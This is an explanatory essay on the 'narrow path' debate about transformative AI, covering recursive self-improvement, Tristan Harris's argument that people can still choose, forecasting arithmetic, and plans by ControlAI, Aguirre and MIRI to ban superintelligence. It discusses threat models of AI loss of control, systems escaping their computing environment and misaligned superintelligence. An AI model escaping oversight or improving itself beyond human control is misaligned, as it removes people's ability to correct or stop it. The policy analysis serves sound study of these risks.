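# The narrow path to a good outcome from transformative AI: what it requires and whether it is still open

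## What a narrow path means, and what it is said to require

In debates about artificial intelligence, a "narrow path" is a course of events that leads to a good outcome only if several demanding conditions are all met. People who use the phrase expect AI to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most of them also think that the companies building it are heading toward a bad outcome, and that people can still change course if they act before AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Critics reply that the path has already closed, that the danger is imaginary, or that the proposed remedies are themselves dangerous.

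### The terms of the debate

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The funder Open Philanthropy has used the term since 2016, though Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, admitted that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Two related terms are defined by AI's abilities rather than its effects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people can, and superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best people at nearly every intellectual task.

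Writers define AGI and superintelligence differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines AGI as a system that matches the median person on a very broad set of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as one that outperforms thousands of experts working together for years. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) sets a higher threshold for AGI, the 90th percentile of skilled adults. Two forecasters who expect the same progress in AI can therefore give different dates for AGI.

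Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One of their main inputs is compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI, often counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. They round the product of these factors, about 11, down to tenfold growth a year.

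Recursive self-improvement would add to that. In this process, AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, with little or no human work. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth of this kind.

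A simple growth model explains the word "explosion". If ability A grows in proportion to itself, so that dA/dt = kA, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays fixed. If better AI also speeds up the research, the growth rate itself rises with A. In the simplest case, dA/dt = kA², the solution is A(t) = A₀/(1 − kA₀t), which reaches infinity at the finite time 1/(kA₀). Nothing physical can do that, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend any such curve into an S, since even fully automated researchers need time, chips and electricity to run experiments. Nobody knows where the curve would bend.

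AI already does some AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes an experiment on an open safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may one day be the weak supervisor. In about a week, two human researchers recovered roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. A group of agents running on Anthropic's model Claude proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with one another and recovered 97%. The agents used 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of compute, while two people work perhaps 80 hours in a normal week. The result also failed to transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment themselves.

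The self-improvement threshold is the point after which AI progress no longer depends on human researchers. Some dispute that it is a sharp point, because people may hand over the work gradually and give up choosing the problems last. Some deny that anyone is near the threshold. Newport (2026) argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that the labs invoke self-improvement to avoid admitting this.

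Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that matter. Anthropic says this could happen if the rare faults of today's models compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. It says well-aligned models could instead find safety solutions that people have missed.

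### Three senses of "narrow"

Some writers call the path narrow because few of the possible futures are good. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill defend a version of this view in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They count a future as "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. They argue that even if humanity survives, only a narrow range of futures would meet this standard unless people make a serious joint effort to aim for the best. In their example, a world of a hundred billion happy, free and peaceful people could still lose most of its potential value through a flaw its inhabitants never notice, such as treating vast numbers of digital minds as property.

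Much of the argument depends on a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the expected product is 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, while one at the 99.9th scores 0.48. A single low factor makes the whole product low. A future with four perfect scores and one 0.1 scores only 0.1, but it would score 0.82 if the factors were averaged, so the result depends heavily on whether value multiplies or adds. The standard for a good outcome is also far stricter than in most policy debates, where it tends to mean that people survive, stay in charge and remain free.

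In a second sense, the path is narrow because many conditions must hold at once. The campaign group ControlAI uses the phrase this way in *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan that sets out conditions for avoiding human extinction and the policies to enforce them. If six independent conditions each have an 80% chance of being met, the chance that all of them are met is 26%; at 90% each, it is 53%. Real conditions are not independent, though. An agreement between rivals, for example, gives researchers more time to work on alignment. It is also not settled which conditions are necessary, and the path is wider if some are not. One reader of *A Narrow Path* objected to its rule against AIs improving other AIs, arguing that it would address few additional dangers and be too unpopular to enact.

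In his TED talk *The Narrow Path*, Tristan Harris (2025), co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, looks for a path between two dangers. He expects decentralised AI to end in chaos and centralised AI to end in dystopia. On the path between them, power would come with responsibility at every level.

Sam Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, uses a similar image. In an interview for the Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, he traced it to *The Narrow Corridor*, a book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson about the balance between the power of the state and the power of society. Hammond argues that AI makes this balance hard to keep because it strengthens both sides at once. He asks listeners to imagine that everyone wakes up with glasses that see through walls and clothing. People could drop their norms of privacy,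 line their houses with copper, or let the government confiscate the glasses and keep them for its own use. They would probably do some of each, but they could not carry on as before.

The second and third senses can conflict over how strict enforcement should be. Stricter enforcement helps people through if the path is a row of gates, but if it is a ridge, stricter enforcement may lead to the danger on the other side, because an authority strong enough to stop all dangerous AI work is also strong enough to abuse its position.

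### The conditions

Writers on AI risk long found it easier to describe failure than success. When Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues published *What success looks like* in June 2022, they remarked that many forum posts sketched failures and far fewer sketched a way through, and they quoted Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy on the "big vacuum" where worked-out visions of a good transition should be. They offered six stories:

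- alignment proves easy;
- many technical and political measures work in combination;
- an accident shocks governments into regulating;
- the first powerful system happens to be aligned;
- the United States and China come to see a shared interest;
- a government project modelled on the Apollo programme gains a safe lead.

They did not think the easy story likely, and they found serious weaknesses in the others. A reader pointed out that even the easy story leaves open what happens if alignment is solved but the first people to use the solution are malicious or have no idea what to do next. A later post, *What does success look like*, says that people still slip into working from failure stories because those are easier to motivate.

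No standard list of conditions exists, but six recur across this literature.

- Safety research and public institutions need enough time to keep up with the technology. ControlAI wants to hold off superintelligence for 20 years, while Anthropic wants the world at least to have the option of slowing or pausing.
- The systems have to be aligned. Without that, the other conditions only postpone the trouble.
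- Rival companies and states have to agree on limits, and they need verification, meaning ways to check that the others are keeping the agreement. Anthropic notes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.
- Labs have to protect their models from thieves, and societies need defences against people who would use AI for hacking or biological attacks. A careful lab gains little if a careless one steals its work.
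- Power over AI has to stay dispersed and its benefits shared. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest an international fund holding shares in the leading AI companies, though they warn that countries with a stake in the profits may care less about costly safety rules.
- Institutions have to be able to act on what they know. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which a model correctly flagged fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, yet the tax department had no clear process for following up.

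Not every scenario needs all six to the same degree. If alignment proved easy, rivals would have less reason to wait for one another, but misuse and concentrated power would remain risks. Hammond is particularly worried about slow institutions. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III*, he predicts that governments that fail to adapt will break up or shrink to a few core tasks, leaving private companies to provide much of the rest, including security.

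### Possible, open and likely

A good outcome is possible if some course of events could lead to it. It is open if existing people and institutions could take the steps that lead to it, with more than a negligible chance of success. It is likely if it will probably happen. People often argue for one of these claims and then conclude a different one.

An outcome can be possible but no longer open if too little time is left to reach it. Anthropic sees no barrier in principle to a verified pause in AI development, and cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent. But such arms control regimes took decades to build, and Anthropic does not expect to have decades. Whether a pause is open therefore depends on how fast people can build the system to verify it, and a step that is open this year may no longer be open in a few years.

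An outcome can also be open and unlikely. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. The institute expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, but it says a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert this. These claims are consistent because the institute is forecasting the result of one course of action and recommending another. Harris draws a similar distinction when he calls a change of course difficult but denies that the present course is inevitable.

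A good outcome can be likely even if the path to it is narrow. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. The likelihood of a good outcome therefore depends on whether anyone with enough influence is aiming for it, and how well. This reasoning led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value, given survival, from less than 1% of what it might be to 5–10%. These figures are judgements about value, not the probability of a good outcome, but they show how much an estimate can change while the target stays the same size.

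Four views of what to do dominate the debate. ControlAI would prohibit superintelligence until people know how to control it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), would do the same and would also bar the development of AGI. Others want the United States and China to slow down together under a deal that each can verify. Anthropic favours continuing to build AI with safeguards while preparing an agreed way to slow down. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and argue that societies should adapt to it step by step, without staking everything on a single path.

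## The argument that people can still choose, and objections to it

All four views take it for granted that people can still choose how AI develops. Tristan Harris has argued for that assumption at length, first in his TED talk of April 2025 and then in a run of interviews in 2026, while promoting *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which he appears. He does not number his steps, but they go roughly like this:

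1. If AI's power spreads freely, the probable result is chaos. If a few companies or states lock it up, the probable result is dystopia.
2. Incentives push developers toward these outcomes. No law of physics does.
3. People who think the present course is inevitable stop looking for another one, and so help to bring it about.
4. Once everyone knows that everyone else sees the danger too, it is rational to coordinate on a different course, even before anyone can describe it.
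5. The chance to do so shrinks as AI takes over its own improvement and people lose the economic and political leverage to insist on anything.
6. People should therefore act now.

### Chaos and dystopia

Harris presents the first step as a diagram with two axes. The horizontal axis, "Let It Rip", represents giving more people access to AI. Developers publish their models, governments deregulate, and every business, laboratory and sixteen-year-old gets the latest system. Fraudsters, hackers and would-be makers of biological weapons get it too, so Harris expects chaos. The vertical axis, "Lock It Down", represents keeping AI with a few trusted companies or a state. Harris expects this to lead to dystopia, and asks whom anyone would trust with a million times more power than everybody else. He adds that people who favour one axis tend not to talk about the outcome it leads to.

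Because the two dangers lie on separate axes rather than at opposite ends of one line, a society can move toward both at once. Criminals could have capable open models in a country whose government also watches everyone. Harris's own organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, thinks society is already moving toward both. *The AI Roadmap*, written by its staff, says that power in the industry keeps concentrating even as open-source releases spread the technology. Separate axes also mean that moving away from one danger need not bring a society closer to the other, and some measures might reduce both. Harris asserts, but does not show, that a society could avoid both permanently.

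He has a separate reason for putting the dangers before the benefits. In an interview with the writer Sam Harris (no relation), which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed in April, he argued that AI's benefits cannot prevent its harms, while its harms can wipe out its benefits. For example, a cancer drug would not stop an engineered pathogen that could kill everyone who might have taken the drug. This is too strong as a general rule, since some benefits prevent harms. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders fix them, and he calls for faster work on such defensive uses in the same interview. The asymmetry holds for irreversible harms that no available defence can stop.

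### Incentives and the belief in inevitability

Harris's main evidence for the second step is his own record on social media. In 2013, as a designer at Google, he predicted that companies competing for attention would leave the public more addicted, distracted and polarised, and he now says that all of it came true. This is his own assessment, and researchers still argue about how much of these trends social media caused. If he was right, people can predict where a technology is heading from the incentives behind it, as the second step requires. The same history gives less support to the rest of his argument, because almost nobody changed those incentives for most of a decade.

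Harris gave a better example of the third step, that belief in inevitability is self-fulfilling, on Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification in March 2026. When DeepMind was starting out around 2011, he said, no other AGI project was credible. Elon Musk came to distrust Google, DeepMind's owner, and helped to found OpenAI as a competitor. According to Harris, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had warned Musk that a second lab would set off a race. Dario Amodei later came to distrust OpenAI and left to start Anthropic. Each founder feared that somebody less careful would build AGI first, and starting another lab gave the next founder more reason to fear the same thing.

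Beliefs helped to create the race, but a change of belief in any one person would not be enough to end it. "If I don't build it, someone else will" may have been false in 2011, but it is mostly true now. A lab head who stops believing it will still have competitors.

Harris accepts this. After a screening of the film, an executive coach told him that senior people at one of the big AI companies agreed with its message and asked what they could possibly do. He had met the same problem in 2023, when people inside the labs urged him to get governments to act and officials in Washington told him they could not move until the public demanded it. His argument that people can still choose is therefore about groups. He thinks no single person, company or ordinary-sized country has enough power to change course, but a large enough public movement would.

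### Common knowledge

Such a movement needs what game theorists call common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. For example, a parent who keeps a child off social media may leave that child isolated, even if every other parent in the class would gladly do the same. Once the parents learn that the others are willing, they can act together with little risk of isolating their children.

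Harris's favourite precedent is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. It depressed Ronald Reagan, and Harris reports that the director later received a White House note crediting the film with a part in the Reykjavik summit between Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Harris says that Soviet television also showed the film, so each side knew the other had seen it. But he dates that broadcast to 1989, after the October 1986 summit. If he is right about the date, the film may have influenced Reagan, but the broadcast could not have created common knowledge between the two countries before the summit.

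Bans on social media for children are a better example. Australia went first, and by Harris's count in April 2026, countries with about a quarter of the world's population had adopted a ban or were moving toward one. He credits the psychologist Jonathan Haidt with making public a worry that many parents already had privately. Still, a country that acts alone loses almost nothing by banning social media for its teenagers but may lose a great deal by holding back its AI industry. The podcaster Chris Williamson pointed out another difference when he interviewed Harris in March 2026 (also transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). People regret two hours of scrolling even as they do it, but most people find AI useful, so restraint would mean giving up something they value.

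Harris also points to signs that people already agree about AI. He cites an NBC News poll in which 57% of Americans said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. He also cites a declaration signed by 46 groups from across the political spectrum, with five principles that include keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentrated power. He says everyone in the room at Davos raised a hand to say they did not want the future AI is heading toward. But these are agreements about what to avoid, and people who share them can still disagree about who should stop, for how long, and who would lose out.

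A more direct test came on 12 September 2026, when the leaders of three of the biggest AI companies seemed to agree that it was time to moderate the pace of frontier development. The next day, Palfrey (2026), in *Holding up more voices in this big week*, welcomed this but noted that it was unclear whether anyone would act differently. If Harris is right, such statements should make it easier for each company to slow down, because each now knows what the others have said in public. But such statements are easy to make, and the companies had a long record of pushing ahead.

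### The deadline

Harris gives a deadline for the fifth step. He told Sam Harris that people have only "the next 12 to 24 months" to secure their political power before they lose it. Counting from April 2026, that period ends between April 2027 and April 2028. He told Williamson that this is "literally the last time that our political voice will matter", but he answered "No one knows" when Williamson asked how long people had left.

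Harris sees two deadlines, one of which is technical. He believes the companies plan to start recursive self-improvement within about a year of March 2026, and he compares that moment to the first nuclear test, when some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He says nobody knows what the process would produce, so people have to set limits before it begins.

The other deadline is economic, and Harris takes it from *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. Countries that discover oil often suffer from what economists call the "resource curse". A government that gets most of its revenue from oil has less reason to educate its people, keep them healthy or listen to them. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect. If data centres produce most of a country's growth, employers no longer need workers and the treasury no longer needs their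 taxes, so strikes put no pressure on either. Harris imagines a country in which AI accounts for 50% or 70% of growth, and asks why its government would keep paying for schools and childcare.

The mechanism is plausible, but the economic and technical deadlines need not coincide. As evidence that displacement has begun, Harris cites Stanford research led by Erik Brynjolfsson, which found a 13% to 16% fall in entry-level employment in the jobs most exposed to AI. That is bad news for graduates, but a workforce can absorb that loss and keep most of its power to strike. Citizens of democracies also have votes, which do not depend on their wages. People could easily keep their economic leverage for a decade after AI starts improving itself unaided, or lose it even if AI never does. Harris does not derive the 12 to 24 months from either deadline.

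The oil comparison does support him about timing. He recommends that countries copy Norway, which put its oil revenue into a public fund. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. If people wait until the new wealth has made them dispensable, they will have a much harder time claiming a share.

### The AI Roadmap

The Center for Humane Technology has turned the argument into seven principles, each with its own reasoning:

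1. **Safety and transparency.** Companies know far more about the risks of their systems than regulators or users do, so independent outsiders should test and oversee them, as they do in aviation and medicine.
2. **A duty of care.** Companies should answer for harms they could have foreseen. They should not escape by arguing that a chatbot's output is protected speech or that an AI product is a legal person.
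3. **Design for well-being.** Companies gain when users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, because dependent users keep talking and hand over more data. Children need special protection from products that imitate intimacy.
4. **Meaningful work.** Companies treat mass job loss as a side effect of innovation, but they could build AI that extends what workers can do, and spend some of the gains on retraining.
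5. **Rights and freedom.** The data that trains models also lets governments and firms track people, who should have control over their data and their likeness.
6. **International limits.** No nation benefits from AI that escapes human control, or that escalates a conflict faster than people can respond.
7. **Balanced power.** A handful of companies and individuals make decisions that affect everyone, so the public should have a say in them and a share in the proceeds.

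In *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, the Center for Humane Technology groups its proposals for carrying these out under norms, laws and product design.

Most of this would be worth doing even if superintelligence never arrived, which makes it easier to support, but it also means that much of the plan has little to do with the pace of AI development. Only the sixth principle deals directly with the race between nations. Harris told Sam Harris that the Center's policy proposals are much smaller than the problems the two had been discussing. He went further in that interview, calling for governments to outlaw recursive self-improvement without people in the loop and to imprison offenders.

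The Roadmap fits the economic timeline better. A law on data rights or public ownership takes years to show its effects, but if citizens get it passed while politicians still need them, it may keep protecting them afterwards.

### Possible is not the same as open

Harris asks whether the laws of physics would push AI into the world if nobody on Earth wanted it. They would not. In a conversation with Sam Harris, he compared AI to an asteroid that people are building themselves and that would vanish if everyone took their hands off the keyboard. But burglary would also vanish if everyone stopped doing it. The thought experiment shows only that an outcome that depends on everybody changing their mind is possible. To show that a good outcome is also open, Harris would have to name steps that somebody could really take.

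People can reject the idea that AI is inevitable without accepting much else he argues. Alexander Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, also says governments should not passively accept that AI is inevitable (interviewed in Farrar, 2026, *Harvard Expert*). Pascal proposes regulating it like any other technology.

Hagens told Harris that AI is "the mother of all collective action problems". Everyone does well if everyone holds back, but if the others will not, each does better by pressing on. Common knowledge of the danger removes this obstacle only if each party would rather wait than run ahead when the others wait. Harris's answer, given most briefly in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), is that the race changes once people fear a loss for everyone more than losing to a rival. That may be true, but it is a claim about what the leaders of companies and states fear,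 and evidence about public opinion does not settle it.

Harris told Hagens that "none of this is likely," but he argues that people have barely tried. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that spending on making AI more powerful exceeds spending on making it safe by about 2,000 to 1. He also says that the main AI safety organisations together spent about as much in a year as the companies spend in a day. His figure for that year varies between interviews, from $133 million to $155 million, and it appears to leave out safety work inside the labs. Even so, the general point has some force. If few people have seriously attempted something, their lack of success is little evidence that it can't be done, though this doesn't show that an attempt would work.

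Sam Harris offered a better reason to think the path is open. He said that in the United States no more than ten people would have to change their minds, which is a far smaller task than persuading eight billion. But each of them answers to investors, a board or an electorate, and may be replaced by someone with a different view. A few people could start a slowdown, but sustaining it would require rules that bind their successors.

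Another reply does not depend on the odds of success. Harris told Hagens that he used to think one had to see the path before setting out. Now he tries to act the way someone who was going to find it would act, and takes satisfaction in having acted with integrity whether or not it works. This is a good reason to try, since an effort can be worth making even when success is unlikely if enough is at stake, but it is not a reason to believe that the odds are good. It also does not help anyone decide what to do, because a lab founder who races to keep less careful people from winning may feel that they are acting with just as much integrity.

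### Do the conditions multiply?

Suppose a good outcome needs five conditions, each with a 70% chance of being met. If they are independent, the chance of meeting all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so a good outcome is unlikely even though each condition will probably be met. The result is very sensitive to these chances, falling to 8% at 60% each and rising to 33% at 80% each. A forecaster who underestimates each condition's chance by ten points will therefore put the probability of a good outcome at about half its correct value.

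Independence matters just as much. Say there is an even chance that governments and companies come to take the danger seriously. If they do, each condition has a 90% chance. If they do not, each has a 50% chance. Any single condition still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all five is now ½(0.9⁵) + ½(0.5⁵), or 31%. Other assumptions give other answers:

| Assumption | Chance of a good outcome |
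|---|---|
| Five independent conditions at 70% | 17% |
| The same, but one condition turns out to be unnecessary | 24% |
| One shared cause raises all five to 90% or lowers all five to 50% | 31% |
| All five are met together or missed together | 70% |
| Three independent routes, each with its own five conditions | 42% |
| Three such routes that have one condition in common | 39% |

In the fifth row, the outcome fails only if all three routes fail, so the chance of success is 1 − (1 − 0.17)³. If every route shares one condition, such as alignment, the chance is only slightly lower. If the routes shared all five conditions, they would be a single route, and the chance would fall to 17%.

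Correlation between the conditions can also lower the chance of meeting all five. If the enforcement that makes rivals wait tends to concentrate power, a world where rivals wait is less likely to be one where power stays dispersed. In the extreme case, the chance of meeting all five could be zero even if every possible world met three or four.

This gives Harris his best reply to the multiplication. He treats public clarity about the danger as a shared cause that improves every other condition. In the example above, if campaigning raises the chance that governments and companies take the danger seriously from 50% to 75%, the chance of a good outcome rises from 31% to 45%. No campaign for a single condition could raise it as much. Whether clarity has such a broad effect is an empirical question, and the September statement by the three companies is so far weak evidence that it does.

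People disputed this kind of arithmetic before the current debate. In *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom* (2015), the forecaster Nate Silver divided the race for the Republican nomination into six stages, gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and estimated his chance of winning at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered the forecast an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He thought people who multiply the probabilities of stages make three mistakes. They forget that a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start. They are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%. And they overlook other ways of reaching the same result.

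Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) applied the method to catastrophe. The first of its six premises is that powerful AI agents become feasible by 2070, and the last two are that they permanently disempower humanity and that this would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith gave the premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He later raised the estimate to more than 10%. Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to this approach in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He argued that any one of many separate paths is enough to cause catastrophe, while survival requires many things to go right.

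So the same arithmetic can make either outcome look unlikely, depending on which one the forecaster breaks into stages. The conclusion depends mostly on what the forecaster assumes will happen if a stage fails. Carlsmith's method assumes that things then go well, while people who speak of a narrow path assume that they go badly. Harris says outright that things would not end well if they continued as they are. Multiplying five numbers cannot support either assumption, but it is still useful for showing which conditions matter most and whether one effort might improve several at once.

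### Panic, fatalism and a date that passes

A deadline may also provoke the wrong reaction. The labs already explain their haste by saying that someone worse might build transformative AI first, and a lab head who hears that only a year remains may decide to go faster. Governments might panic and take too much power. Williamson asked Harris whether he would accept a worldwide totalitarian state if the alternative might be the destruction of humanity. Harris would not choose. When Williamson added that people who gain such power almost never give it back, Harris answered that this is why any central power needs built-in checks. A deadline leaves little time to design them.

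Others may give up. Harris told Williamson that an ordinary listener would have every reason to feel overwhelmed, depressed or nihilistic, or to decide that it was all nonsense and write a nasty comment. He has also noticed what he calls a rubber band effect, in which the evidence changes how people think for an evening, but a week later they think as they did before.

Research on frightening messages is more encouraging than this suggests. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers with about 27,000 participants and found that such messages had a modest effect in the intended direction, about 0.29 standard deviations. They identified no circumstances in which the messages backfired. The messages worked better when they included something effective people could do, and better for one-off actions than for habits. Much of this research concerns health,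 where a person can get a vaccination or a scan, but Harris is asking for years of political attention, which is closer to a habit.

Harris suggests things people can do, and hopes they will come away with "inspired urgency". Some of his suggestions have little bearing on the danger, such as turning a phone's screen grey, which he counts as part of the movement. Boycotts are more promising. He says downloads of Anthropic's Claude jumped after the company's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. When Hagens doubted that losing subscriptions at $20 a month would trouble such large companies, Harris answered that investors watch subscriber growth, so even a small fall would hurt. But he admitted that customers who leave one frontier lab for another reward better behaviour without slowing the race.

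Finally, the date may pass without any obvious change. Sam Harris cited the year 2000 computer bug, when experts predicted widespread failures, almost nothing happened, and many people concluded that the fear had been imaginary. But programmers had spent years repairing the systems, so the quiet New Year could have meant either a false alarm or a successful repair. Harris's deadline has the same weakness. If people still vote, strike and pass laws about AI in May 2028, critics will call the warning false and supporters may say that it worked. Harris could make the claim testable by saying now what the loss of leverage would look like, for example a general strike that a government could safely ignore.

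## Prohibit superintelligence until it can be controlled

If people will lose the power to choose once AI improves itself, the most direct response is to forbid that step. ControlAI, Aguirre and a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have each published a plan to do this. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought a ban on superintelligence to Congress.

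### The case for stopping early

MIRI expects a superintelligence built with present methods to pursue the wrong goals, but its governance team argues for a ban on grounds that don't require sharing that expectation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction, which they describe as a common estimate among experts. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

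A 10% risk is a reason for caution, but the case for stopping before the self-improvement threshold also depends on how developers learn what a model can do. They train it first and test it afterwards, and nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. A rule to stop when a model becomes dangerous would therefore take effect only once the dangerous model existed. If that model could do AI research, halting further training would not be enough, because anyone with a copy could run it to look for better algorithms. Governments would then also have to control how people run AI, which Scher and colleagues expect to require much more invasive measures.

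Waiting also makes a ban harder to enforce. More chips spread to more places, and governments that come to see AI as decisive may build secret data centres. Scher and colleagues doubt that such centres exist on a large scale yet. Stopping too late is also a worse mistake than stopping too early, because a government can lift a premature ban but may have no chance to make up for a late one.

This last point is weaker than it seems, because it would have supported a halt in 2020 just as well, and no number of harmless models could count against it. Stopping early also isn't always reversible, since a country that stops alone may lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a joint pause by the two countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years. They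 conclude that the ban has to be worldwide.

ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) compare superintelligence to nerve gas and lab-grown plagues, which no company or government should develop. The comparison makes a ban sound familiar, but it overstates the chances of getting one, because few governments think a plague would make them rich or win them a war. By contrast, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

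### A Narrow Path

ControlAI divides its plan into three phases. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries pass laws and set up regulators to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions so that the ban holds despite rivalry between states and attempts by rogue developers to evade it. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", scientists learn how to measure intelligence and how to engineer AI that is safe by design, and people then build transformative AI under human control.

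Four safety conditions do most of the work in Phase 0:

- no AI may improve other AIs;
- no AI may be capable of breaking out of the computer environment its developers put it in;
- no AI may be "unbounded", meaning that its developers cannot say in advance what it will be unable to do;
- no AI may be so generally intelligent that it outperforms people across general tasks.

The limit on general intelligence rules out superintelligence directly. The other conditions are meant to stop anyone from reaching it by accident or faster than a regulator can react, and they are demanding. *A Narrow Path* itself says that nobody can currently predict how intelligent an advanced AI will be before it exists, so no frontier lab could meet a strict reading of the condition on unbounded systems today.

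The rule against AIs improving AIs has drawn the most criticism. When a reader called it too unpopular to enact, ControlAI answered that it applies only to "found systems", meaning systems found by mathematical optimisation rather than written as code by people. ControlAI said this leaves most harmless software alone and affects a very small part of all AI activity. A reader then asked whether the term covers nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, because developers find the weights of such models by gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers little by little to reduce the model's errors.

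The definition does cover found systems, which are a tiny share of the world's software but most of the AI that people pay for, so it spares far less than ControlAI suggested. But the rule forbids only one use of these systems. ChatGPT could still draft letters or repair a payroll program, but it could not help write the training code for its successor. Labs would probably also have to stop their routine practice of training new models on older models' answers. The experiment in which Claude agents outdid two human researchers would probably be illegal too, even though its subject was safety.

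### Keep the Future Human

Aguirre would set the limit lower, at AGI. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. A bot that bids in auctions acts on its own but can do little besides bid. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, far surpasses human players but only at that game. A small language model can discuss almost anything, though not very well. Nobody could replace a workforce or a government with any of these. A system with all three properties could take on almost any task, do it better than a person and keep working without direction. Aguirre would prohibit such systems and require great care with those that have two of the properties.

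Aguirre calls everything short of the full combination tool AI. It includes narrow systems with superhuman ability, general systems that answer questions but do not act, and composites in which several limited programs work together while people monitor what passes between them. For tools with some autonomy, he wants a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Aircraft engineers already work this way. For AI, he hopes for mathematical proofs, for example that a person can always switch a program off. So far, such proofs work for short programs and simple properties. Extending them to a large model is much harder, partly because a proof about what the code does holds only if its assumptions about the world in which the code runs are true.

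Aguirre expects even tool AI to displace many workers over a period of years and to make scams, propaganda and addictive feeds more effective. He is unsure whether societies could manage these harms.

He relies on two measures to keep developers below the line, the first of which is a compute cap. *Keep the Future Human* proposes that an international agency agree on limits with the countries that sign, and that each country write them into law. The agency could lower the cap when better algorithms made a given amount of compute more dangerous, or raise it if developers could offer something close to provable safety.

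The other instrument is liability. Aguirre wants the law to treat creating and operating AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a category that courts have applied to work with explosives. Liability for such activities is strict, so a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. A developer could avoid strict liability by leaving out one of the three properties, and its insurers and investors would probably press it to do so. But liability cannot deter developers from risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, so preventing extinction depends on the cap alone.

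### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement sets the most exact limits. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring by inspectors for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the limits, first through diplomacy and sanctions against violators and, as a last resort, by disrupting their projects.

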